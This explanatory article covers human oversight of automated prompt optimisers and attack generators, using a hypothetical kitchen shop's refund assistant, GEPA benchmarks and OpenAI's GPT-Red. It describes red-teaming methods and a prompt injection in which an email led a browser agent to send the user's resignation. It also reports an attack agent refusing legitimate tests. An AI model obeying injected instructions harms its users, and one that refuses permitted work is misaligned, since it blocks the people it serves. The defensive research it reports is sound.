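# Human oversight of automated prompt optimisation and adversarial test generation

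## What are these automated loops, and where does human review drop out?

Automated prompt optimisation uses software to rewrite the instructions that steer an AI system. Automated adversarial test generation uses software to invent inputs that make such a system misbehave, so that its owner can find weaknesses before someone else does. A company can run either process alone or join them. When they are joined, a successful attack leads to new instructions, which can reach customers without anyone having read the attack or the instructions.

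Both techniques apply to systems built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to write replies to whatever it receives. A company that wants one for customer service usually rents access to a general model and steers it with a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before any user speaks to it. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the ones used in the Claude apps. The app supplies this text at the start of every conversation. It contains current facts and encourages habits such as objective discussion, and Anthropic revises it from time to time. Users see little of this text. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, and many chats use others.

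A hypothetical online kitchen equipment shop has a customer service assistant that can issue refunds itself. Its system prompt contains about a page of instructions to be polite, look up the order, refund goods returned within thirty days, and pass anything unusual to staff.

### One trip round the loop

The shop wants to know whether a customer can talk the assistant into a refund that the policy forbids. Attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses is called red teaming. People can do this by hand or with an attack generator. The generator is software, often a second language model, that writes large numbers of customer messages, sends them to the assistant and records which ones succeed. Suppose one message falsely claims that the staff have already agreed to a refund, and the assistant refunds a pan bought two years ago.

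That failure goes to a prompt optimiser, a program that proposes new versions of a prompt, scores them and keeps the better ones. In their survey *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count it as an advantage that such methods can improve prompts "with minimal human oversight". The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task as a search through a space of possible prompts. The program estimates how well each prompt it tries performs and, when the search stops, returns the one with the highest estimate.

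*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical version. The researchers ran the current prompt on a set of training examples and collected the wrong answers. They gave the prompt and its failures to a language model, which wrote revised prompts, then tested the revisions on different examples and kept the one that scored highest. They allowed three rounds and reserved a separate set of examples for the final measurement. In the shop's case, the program sends the model the old instructions and the conversation about the pan, and gets back a version with an extra paragraph saying to disregard any promise of a refund that does not appear in the order record.

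To test whether a new version is better, the shop can check the payment log to see whether money went out. The log doesn't show whether the assistant was helpful or fair, so the shop also uses a judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. *Self-Evolving Agents*, a worked example by OpenAI and the consultancy Bain, combines the two kinds of scoring. Its assistant summarises documents about a drug's manufacture. Two short programs check the summary's length and its chemical names, a third measure compares its wording with the source, and a judge gives a mark between 0 and 1 for how well it preserves the technical facts. As OpenAI describes it, the prompt is rewritten until the combined score passes a target, say 0.8, and the version that reaches the target replaces the old one. If the attempts run out first, say after ten, engineers receive an alert.

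When the shop's new prompt replaces the old one in the same way, the shop has a closed loop, in which test results change the deployed system without a person's approval. The next customer then deals with an assistant whose refund rules no employee has read.

### Where a person could act

The first chance for human review comes before anything runs, when someone chooses the objective. This step is hard to skip, because the software needs a score to raise, but it is easy to rush. If the manager picks "fewest wrongful refunds", an assistant that never gives refunds gets a perfect score. In AWS's *Recommendations*, the documentation for a prompt-rewriting service from Amazon's cloud business, the owner names one evaluator as the "reward signal" and the service rewrites the system prompt to score better on it. The objective also includes the rule for passing. In OpenAI's sample run, the original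 prompt averaged 0.805 across the four graders on the first piece of text and failed, while the third version averaged 0.762 on the same text and passed, because the rule accepted any summary that satisfied three of the four graders. That rule may be sensible, but someone had to choose it, and a manager who saw only "passed" would not know that the average had fallen.

The choice of test data also matters. If the shop tests its new prompt only on attacks, the judge never scores a conversation in which an honest customer with a cracked casserole dish gets turned away. This choice can pass to software almost unnoticed. *Introducing Duet Autopilot* (Jiang, 2026) describes a product close to the shop's loop, made by Decagon, a company that sells customer service agents. The product finds conversations that went badly, rewrites the agent's instructions, and tests each change on the conversation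 that exposed the problem and on a standing set of several hundred others. The software picks that standing set and extends it as new conversations come in.

By human review, most people mean approval of the change, in which a person compares the old and new instructions and accepts or rejects the difference. Decagon keeps this step. According to Jiang, the reviewer sees the problems found, the proposed changes, the test results and the exact differences in wording, and no change reaches customers without human approval.

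After release, someone can monitor the results, which for the shop means refund totals, complaints and a sample of conversations. Software can do much of the counting. For example, AWS's *AgentCore optimization* describes splitting live traffic between two versions of a prompt and scoring every session under each. A person still has to look at the figures and know what counts as a bad one.

Finally, someone can stop the loop by pausing the optimiser or rolling back to an earlier version known to work. In OpenAI's design, an alert is meant to bring in an engineer at this point. But when every attempt fails, the demonstration code prints a message and carries the latest version of the prompt forward to the next document. OpenAI explains that printed messages stand in for proper monitoring in the example, so this shortcut is not a recommendation. Still, a team that copied the code unchanged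 would remove the engineer from this step without deciding to.

These points lead to the three arrangements that matter most for a change to a live system. Under approval before release, no change reaches users until a person accepts it. Under monitoring after release, the change goes live automatically, and a person watches the results and can undo it. With no review, no person does either, though automatic checks may still block some changes. One difference for the shop is money. Rejecting a bad refund rule before release takes some of a reviewer's time, but if the rule goes live on Tuesday and a monitor catches it on Friday, the shop loses whatever the assistant paid out under it in between.

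A single pipeline can involve people at some points and not others. Suppose the shop's manager sets the objective in January, software assembles the tests, new prompts go live unread, an accountant checks the refund totals each week, and nobody is responsible for switching the system off. People are involved at only two of these five points. The shop could truthfully tell a regulator that it has "a human in the loop", but the regulator would learn very little from that about which points people oversee.

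Suppliers largely let customers decide how much human review to keep. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* describes a workflow that can end with a developer approving the changes or with software merging and deploying them, and states that "the degree of automation is up to the developer". OpenAI calls the reviewed form a common starting point and expects some teams to automate further as they come to trust their tests. For its self-evolving summariser, which accepts new prompts based on score alone, OpenAI advises adding guardrails and human approval in real use. AWS's service can automatically save a rewritten prompt as a new version, but this does not release it, and AWS tells customers to review and test the output before applying it.

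Decagon's description of its product changed within three months. In June the company emphasised approval of each change. By September, Jiang (2026), in *Autopilot in production*, expected oversight to shift from judging individual changes towards setting the right objectives, context and thresholds at the outset. The same post quotes a manager at Perpay, a lender that uses the software, as saying that his company accepts almost 100% of the software's suggestions. This figure comes from a vendor's marketing, and it could mean either that the suggestions are very good or that reviewers have stopped reading them closely.

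### Why teams automate

The most obvious reason human review drops out is volume. Salesforce counts more than 11 million calls a day to Agentforce, its line of customer service agents. A reviewer who checked 500 a day would see one in 22,000. Salesforce says human experts usually spot a recurring problem, guess at fixes, ship one and roll it back if it fails. Even the shop, with perhaps a few hundred conversations a day, has nobody whose job is to read them.

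Some failures are also hard to see one conversation at a time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) gives as its main example a failure that raises no error, looks fine on a dashboard and comes to light weeks later through complaints. AWS's software looks for patterns across hundreds of sessions. If the shop's assistant is slightly too generous to customers who mention a staff member, each refund may look reasonable to a reader, and the problem shows only when the refunds are counted. The argument here is that software does part of the job better than people, as well as more cheaply. AWS and Salesforce sell this software, which is a reason to discount their accounts of the problem somewhat, but the argument from the volume of conversations doesn't depend on those accounts.

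Attacks are another reason for dropping human review. Someone who finds a way to extract refunds can share it the same afternoon and use a language model to produce variations. If the shop's review takes two weeks, the weakness stays open during that time. A fair comparison has to count this longer exposure as well as reviewers' wages.

Automation also saves experts' time. OpenAI recommends using an automated judge during development partly because it saves the time of regulatory specialists, who are the people best able to judge its drug summaries. Prompt edits also need retesting. Salesforce found that the agent on its own help site had recommended a competitor's product to a customer. Staff added instructions to prevent that, and the agent overcorrected. Any fix can break behaviour that used to be right, so someone ought to retest the whole assistant after every small edit. Jiang says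 that in practice teams either spend heavily on this retesting or ship without being sure. Software that reruns several hundred conversations after each edit removes much of the need to choose, provided that they are the right conversations.

### Changing the prompt and retraining the model

The shop could instead have dealt with the pan by retraining the model. The common form of retraining is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of correct behaviour and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine its replies. Anthropic tells developers that fine-tuning can take hours or even days and needs substantial labelled data, while a prompt change gives nearly instant results. The gap can be far wider in a working business, because someone must first collect the examples. *Agent-in-the-Loop*, a paper on customer support by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, reports that retraining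 cycles took months before its method was introduced. Teams still retrain when no rewording of the prompt makes the assistant reliable enough.

Prompts are useful for oversight because people can read them. The shop's manager can read the new paragraph on refunds and object to it, which wouldn't be possible if the policy were encoded in a model's weights. But someone who can read an instruction may still not know what it will do. In *What is prompt optimization?*, an introduction from IBM, Gadesha notes that even small changes to a prompt can make the output better or worse.

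A prompt change is also easy to reverse if someone has kept the old prompt. AWS stores each configuration as a versioned snapshot that nobody can alter, and lets the owner change an agent's behaviour without redeploying its software. But many companies run their checks when they release new code, so a change that involves no new code may bypass them.

A prompt change takes effect at once for every later user, as happened with the chatbot Grok in May 2025. Its maker, xAI, said that someone had modified the system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May. The Decoder reported that Grok then produced politically charged replies about "white genocide". xAI restored the previous prompt. No optimiser was involved; whoever made the edit had bypassed xAI's existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.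 xAI promised a review that employees could not bypass and a team to watch round the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, which amounts to approval before release and monitoring after it. Restoring the prompt corrected Grok's later answers but not the ones people had already read. Similarly, a rollback at the shop would restore the old refund rule but would not recover money already paid out.

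Loops that run with few people involved raise three concerns. The first is drift, where the assistant moves away from what the shop intended even though every change passed its test. The second is security, because an outsider may be able to corrupt what the optimiser learns from, and an attack generator produces attacks that work. The third is that accountability may weaken, because when the assistant wrongs a customer, the shop may be unable to name anyone who chose the instruction that caused it.

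## How does a program rewrite a prompt, and how much does it gain?

Prompt optimisers differ in detail, but most follow the same routine as the shop's. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a company can use it on a model that it only rents. The owner supplies a starting prompt, some sample cases and a way to score answers, and the program then works through these steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of sample cases.
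2. Score the outputs.
3. Give a language model the prompt and the failed cases, and ask what went wrong.
4. Have that model write one or more revised prompts.
5. Run and score the revisions.
6. Keep a revision that scores higher and discard one that doesn't.
7. Stop if the score is good enough or the budget has run out, and otherwise start again.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* used a sample of only 100, 200 or 300 examples for the whole search, and told the rewriting model not to change the task or the output format.

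As a formula, the program looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu\big(\Phi_\pi(x_i),\, m_i\big)$$

π is a prompt, x_i is one of n sample cases, and Φ_π(x_i) is the system's output on that case under that prompt. The scorer μ compares the output with m_i, the information needed to judge the case, such as the right answer, and returns a score between 0 and 1. "Arg max" means the π that makes the expression largest, so π* is the prompt with the highest average score on the sample.

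The owner, though, cares about customers who haven't written in yet. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore define the goal as the highest expected score over all the cases the system might meet, within a cap on rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one case, plus the scoring. No program can compute that expectation directly, so the program uses the sample average as an estimate, which is poor when the sample is too small.

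### Scores, worked examples and written criticism

The methods differ mainly in what information they give the rewriting model and which prompts they keep. *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question* (Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk, 2026) describes how the earliest methods treated the prompt as a list of numbers and adjusted it with gradients, the calculations used in training to work out which way to move each number. This required access to the model's internals and produced prompts that nobody could read.

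Later methods had a language model write candidate prompts in ordinary words. One of them, OPRO, shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one, but a score of 0.4 doesn't show which instruction to change. In a comparison on maths problems, *MAGE* (2026) found that OPRO's final prompt had the same accuracy as its starting prompt, 62.4%.

*TextGrad* (2024) keeps the structure of gradient-based training but replaces the numbers with written criticism. It treats a system as a chain of parts, with the prompt at one end and the scored result at the other. The program works backwards from the result. At each part, a language model comments on that part's input, taking into account the comments already made on later parts. In the shop's case, the model might comment first that the refund broke the policy, then that the assistant ignored the order date in the step before,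 and finally that the prompt should make the order date decisive.

MIPROv2 works with DSPy, a framework for building software out of several language model calls. It searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples, which show the model what a good answer looks like. In the setting that Agrawal and colleagues used, it drafts 18 versions of the instructions and 18 sets of examples. That makes 324 combinations for one prompt and over 100,000 for a system with two, so it tests only some of them. It uses the results to build a statistical model of which choices tend to score well, then uses that model to decide what to test next. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original version, MIPRO, which beat the methods it was compared with on five of seven programs, by as much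 as 13% in accuracy.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the rewriting model much more information, including the system's transcript on each case, with its reasoning and tool use, and any text the scorer produced while marking, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria. GEPA keeps several prompts at once, each the best so far on at least one case. According to Agrawal and colleagues, a program that always builds on the single best prompt tends to get stuck, because it spends its budget refining one idea that has stopped improving.

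### Two rounds of GEPA on three cases

Suppose the shop sets aside three cases for comparing prompts: the false claim about the pan, the honest complaint about the casserole dish, and a gift return with no order number. All the scores here are invented.

| Prompt | Pan | Casserole | Gift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| B (written in round 1, from A) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
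| C (written in round 2, from A) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

In round 1 the pool holds only prompt A, so the program picks A and runs it on three other conversations, the batch size that Agrawal and colleagues used. A averages 0.4. A language model processes the transcripts and the scorer's comments, attributes the low score to the assistant accepting the claims of anyone who mentions staff, and writes prompt B, which tells the assistant to disregard any promise missing from the order record. B averages 0.7 on the same three conversations. Because B scored higher than A, it joins the pool and the program scores it on the three comparison cases. If B had scored no higher than A, the program would have discarded it without running the comparison cases.

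B now has the better average, but GEPA keeps A as a possible parent because A is still the best on the casserole. A program that always built on its best prompt would ignore A from here on. GEPA picks the next parent at random, weighted by the number of cases on which each prompt leads, so B has a two-in-three chance of being picked and A has a one-in-three chance.

Suppose the program selects A as the parent in round 2. On a new batch, the assistant turns away people returning gifts, so the model writes prompt C, which tells the assistant to pass gift returns to staff. C beats A on the batch, and the program adds it to the pool. On the comparison cases, C ties with A on the casserole and beats it on the other two, so the program stops using A as a parent. B can still be a parent because it scores highest on the pan.

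If the budget runs out now, GEPA returns C, which has the highest average. But C handles the pan almost as badly as the original did, and the pan is the reason the shop started. With more rounds, the program might combine the two new rules in one prompt. If one case matters more to the owner than the others, someone has to give it more weight in the score or add a rule that no prompt may fail it.

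### Gains over retraining and over other optimisers

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, using the small open model Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers are spread over several documents. In HoVer, a system must find the documents needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without leaking private details. The other two are maths tests. They also trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that updates the model's weights using the scores as rewards. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B as percentages.

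| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA averaged about 6 points more than GRPO and 7 more than MIPROv2. It needed roughly 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per task, against 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO scored highest on AIME, a school maths competition, and MIPROv2 made the system worse on three of the six tasks. On GPT-4.1 mini, where the comparison covered only prompt optimisers, GEPA gained 12.2 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for TextGrad and 5.6 for MIPROv2. The GEPA runs on that model cost $86 in total.

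These results give one score for each method, model and task, and don't show how much scores vary across repeated optimisation runs. This omission matters most on AIME, which has only 30 questions. The researchers asked each question five times, so GEPA's gain there on Qwen3 8B is seven more correct answers out of 150. A gain of 20 points on HotpotQA's 300 test questions is much harder to attribute to chance.

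Keeping several prompts seems to account for a good part of the gain. On four of the tasks, a version of GEPA that always built on the best prompt gained 6.1 points, while the normal version gained 12.4. GEPA's merge feature, which combines two versions of a system that have improved different prompts, is less dependable. On Qwen3 8B, it lowered the IFBench score to 28.2%, well below the starting prompt's score. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, tried nine configurations and found that merging could help both models with the right settings. An owner can't easily tell in advance which merges GEPA will accept, because features of the prompts did not predict this.

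Later work also reports gains. In *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), a variant of GEPA that runs 20 full tests of candidate prompts instead of 30 improved on the starting system by up to 11.2 points. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A hand-written prompt gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. The GEPA result comes from a single optimisation run, so another run might do better or worse.

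Some of the DeepSeek gain came from how the model presented its answers. The new prompt told it to output only the final answer and to write exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched. That is a real improvement if another program has to read the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model got better at maths.

### When a hand-written prompt does as well

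The worst result for GEPA comes from *MAGE*, which also presents a rival optimiser. With small training sets, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on the final maths test, compared with 62.4% for the prompt they started from. A fixed prompt that asked the model to reason step by step scored 70.0%, higher than any of the optimisers that rewrite by reflecting on failures, and needed no optimisation. According to *MAGE*, GEPA overfitted by writing rules that suited the few failures it had seen but made the model worse on everything else.

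Most comparisons start from a prompt of a sentence or two, which is easy to beat. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues at the translation company Smartling instead compared GEPA's prompts with prompts written by experts. They tested five model configurations on three language tasks, with about 1,000 or more test examples per task. On translation and on inserting the correct terminology, most differences were not statistically significant. Two of the newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, translated best with the expert prompt, while the older GPT-4.1-mini did better with generated ones. When the task was checking translations for errors, the expert prompts were better at finding errors and GEPA's were better at classifying them.

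The researchers ran GEPA in its lightest setting, so a bigger budget might have helped it. But GEPA also had professional linguists' answers to learn from, whereas an expert can in principle write a prompt without any labelled data. Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2025), who found both optimisation with DSPy and revision by hand unreliable when such answers were scarce. The shop would probably be in the same position, with plenty of conversations but very few labelled with what the assistant should have done.

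An optimised prompt may also lose its advantage when the model changes, though the evidence is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B, moved them to GPT-4.1 mini and still gained 9 points. Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simplified GEPA and tried them on three other models. A hand-written prompt did better than the optimised one on both of their tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on one with GLM 5. Their scores are all multiples of one thirty-sixth, which suggests that each test had 36 questions and that several of these differences amount to one question. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) also found that gains often failed to carry over, across several optimisers, models and benchmarks. The failures depended on the combination of edit type and task type, so they were not just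 noise.

*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding assistant built on a framework that began as a testbed for GEPA and similar methods. Sen, who co-wrote the GEPA paper, tuned the assistant's system prompt by hand, drawing on long experience of how it behaved. Like the translation results, his choice suggests that someone who knows the job well and watches the system closely may gain little from an optimiser, though one developer's choice is not a measurement. The case for an optimiser is stronger where nobody has that knowledge or time, and where good test data exists.

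### OpenAI's recipe as working code

OpenAI's drug-document summariser is an example of these choices in a program that runs by itself. A scheduler checks for new documents, every 24 hours in the example, and starts the loop when it finds any. If the summary of one section fails its test, the program rewrites the prompt. Four graders score each summary, with a pass mark of 0.8 for chemical names and 0.85 for the other three. A summary passes if it meets at least three of the four marks or if its average score is at least 0.85.

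The rewriting model receives the old prompt, the section, the summary and the graders' complaints. The demonstration allows three attempts per section. In the sample run of five sections, the program wrote five new versions of the prompt and ended with the last one as its prompt.

OpenAI says the program's final version is the prompt with the highest total score, but the code restores whichever prompt passed most recently. In the sample run, both rules happen to pick version 5. A total also favours prompts that stay in use longer, because each further section adds to it. Version 5 averaged 0.802 over three sections, and the original prompt scored 0.805 on one. They weren't tested on the same text, so the run can't show which is better. GEPA avoids this problem by scoring every prompt in its pool on the same cases.

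OpenAI acknowledges that testing one section at a time risks overfitting to the latest complaint, and recommends GEPA as the more robust method. Its own demonstration of GEPA, run on a deliberately small budget, provides little evidence for this. The average score on three validation sections rose from 0.218 to 0.235. OpenAI describes these sections as separate from the training data, but the code copies them from the training set and leaves the originals in it.

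People write the starting prompt, the graders, the pass marks and the template that sets the rewriting model's goal. They also decide when the loop should run, and research has not produced a general rule for this. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this timing for judges, whose agreement with human ratings can decline as the conversations they score change. On streams of 500 customer service messages, they compared optimising at set intervals with optimising whenever recent errors passed a threshold. The best optimiser and the best timing both varied between settings. Every message in these tests had accurate human ratings available. They did not test the ratings a shop would get, which would arrive late, cover few conversations and come from customers who disagree. Such ratings can also be tampered with.

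### What the rewritten prompts look like

Optimised prompts contain practical advice based on earlier mistakes. For HotpotQA, GEPA began with a one-line instruction to write a search query from a question and a summary. The final prompt has several headed sections, with an explanation that the first search usually covers only one side of the question and an example in which the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region. Pandey and colleagues saw the same change in their science prompts, which went from stating the task to explaining how to do it, with named theorems and warnings about common mistakes.

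Prompts tend to grow as a program rewrites them. In that study, the final prompts had about twice as many characters as the initial ones. GEPA's standard instructions make this likely, because they require the rewriting model to include every niche fact about the task in the prompt. Even so, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which consist mostly of worked examples.

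In OpenAI's sample run, the summariser's prompt grew from 13 words to more than 300. The rewriting template required prompts to preserve all explicit information "without paraphrasing or omission", and successive versions became stricter. The final prompt told the summariser not to paraphrase, summarise or compress anything, and to produce output identical to the source in content and structure. It still passed the automated test on three sections in a row.

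## How does a program generate attacks, and how do the results change the system?

A prompt optimiser can learn only from the failures it receives. In the shop's loop, an attack generator supplies many of them, using a similar cycle. It proposes an attack, observes the system's response, scores how close the attack came to its goal, and adjusts the next attempt. If the shop's assistant refused a refund but offered to look into it, a judge might score that as a near miss, and the generator would build on the attack message instead of starting again.

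The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. Some researchers instead count the share of test scenarios in which at least one of several attempts worked, and the two can differ a lot. If each attempt has an independent 1.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.015)^{15}\approx 0.20$$

A supplier could truthfully publish either 1.5% or 20%, but 20% is the figure that matters to a fraudster who can message the shop 15 times for free.

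### Prompting, searching and training

The simplest generator is an ordinary language model instructed to attack. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, credits Perez and colleagues with using one language model to write test attacks on another in 2022. Other early methods adjusted strings of characters directly. These often needed access to the target's internals and transferred poorly to new models, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on its own attack generator.

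A second family of methods searches over variants of an attack. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (2023) writes several versions of an attack, drops those that a judge scores poorly and writes new variants of the rest. Genetic search keeps a varied population of attacks and develops it over many generations. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed each method about 250 attempts per task, and describes that effort as worthwhile for a demanding final test but impractical for producing thousands of attacks.

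The third family trains the attacking model itself, often with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA. The attacker writes a group of attempts at one goal. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the training program converts the reward into an advantage:

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of eight messages win a refund from the shop's assistant, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes messages like the successes more likely. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the attacker learns nothing. *PISmith* (2026) reports this problem in attacks on a hardened model. Under standard training, the average reward stayed near zero and the attacker stopped exploring, so the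 researchers added an incentive for varied output.

A trained attacker model can also search for attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that OpenAI built to test its browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for a user. The attacker looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, and tried each draft in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email containing such instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

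### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a more heavily trained attacker, in July 2026. OpenAI used self-play, training the attacker and several defending models against each other at the same time. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as a web search or a coding job, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting private data sent to an outsider. In the injection rounds, the attacker may change only a small part of what the defender will read, such as one search result or the body of an email. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Software then checks that the attack stays within the limits, puts it in place and lets the defender continue its task.

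GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack achieves the goal within those limits. An attack that breaks them earns nothing, because otherwise the attacker could win by editing things that no real outsider could reach. The defender must both ignore the attack and finish the original task to earn its reward, because if it only had to resist, it could learn to do nothing. In another kind of round, the attacker tries to get the defender to give forbidden help. A grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

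During training, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly saw the attacker's success rate fall when the defender learned to resist one kind of attack, until the attacker found another. They also found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model.

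OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports the best-known result. GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios and the human attacks come from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who work at the security company Gray Swan, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and at British and American government institutes. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the competition.

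Part of that gap comes from being able to test drafts on the target. With no special training, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could try drafts on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same access, so the training evidently helped too. It also worked outside the laboratory, against a live vending machine agent. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

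OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI also reports that Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and that the training did not reduce its general abilities.

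A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks should do well against GPT-Red, so results on unfamiliar attacks are more informative. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and every coding scenario from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests and 89% in the best of them. Labelling errors prevent any model from getting a perfect score, but the failure rates in these tests are still far above 0.05%.

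OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that independent testing is still needed. The closest thing to an outside check seems to come from a competitor. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces what appear to be Anthropic's figures for a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is placed in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

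Anthropic has an interest in that ranking, but both sets of figures could be right, because OpenAI's sixfold improvement concerns direct attacks. Wallace and colleagues report a success rate below 4% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6, but they averaged over attempts, and a low rate per attempt is compatible with a 20% success rate over 15 attempts. The outside figures show no clear improvement from GPT-5.5 to Sol. This may be partly because earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped to train GPT-5.5. On present evidence, GPT-Red made OpenAI's models much harder to break with the kinds of attack it generates, but its effect on other attacks is less certain.

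### Reports and retraining

A successful attack can change the system in three ways. It can go into a report for a person, become training data for the next model, or trigger an automatic change to a prompt or policy.

The security firm Dreadnode built a test agent for the first route. An operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, has a judge score the results and writes up the findings. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator used it to run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 harmful goals and succeeded 85% of the time.

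According to Dreadnode's paper, the three hours covered only part of what the agent can test, and a comprehensive assessment takes days. Co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses legitimate tests because its underlying model takes the operator's goal to be harmful. For that reason, the team used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both to write the attacks and to judge them. If Kimi has a mistaken idea of what counts as harmful, this could affect both the attacks and the judgments behind the 85% figure. The team has not formally compared the agent with expert testers, whom Dheekonda still considers better at long chains of reasoning and unfamiliar kinds of attack. He also confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing some of the harmful outputs. Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so the result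 is weak evidence about current frontier models.

With this route, the system doesn't change until a reviewer acts on the report. The reviewer has to work out which of several hundred findings are real weaknesses and which are mistakes by the judge, so the agent speeds up testing but gives the reviewer more to read.

The second route is adversarial training, in which developers retrain the model on attacks that worked. OpenAI did this with its browser agent in December 2025, after its attacker found a new class of prompt injection. The company trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and released it to all users. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions that the model receives, so one finding can change the system by more than one route.

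### A filter that writes its own rules

Slater built and tested a system that follows the third route. It surrounds a language model with five components:

- The Warden checks each incoming request against the current rules and blocks any that match.
- The Adjudicator, a judge that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the model's answer before the user sees it.
- The Policy Synthesis Module, which runs on GPT-4 Turbo, writes a new rule whenever the Adjudicator finds a harmful answer.
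- The Adaptive Policy Store holds the rules.
- The Oversight Interface lets a person inspect the rules and switch them off.

Some rules match patterns of words, and others match requests similar in meaning to an earlier attack. A rule takes about two seconds to write and applies immediately. The model and its system prompt stay the same, but what users may ask changes without anyone's approval, so this is a closed loop. If someone watches the dashboard, that counts as monitoring after release.

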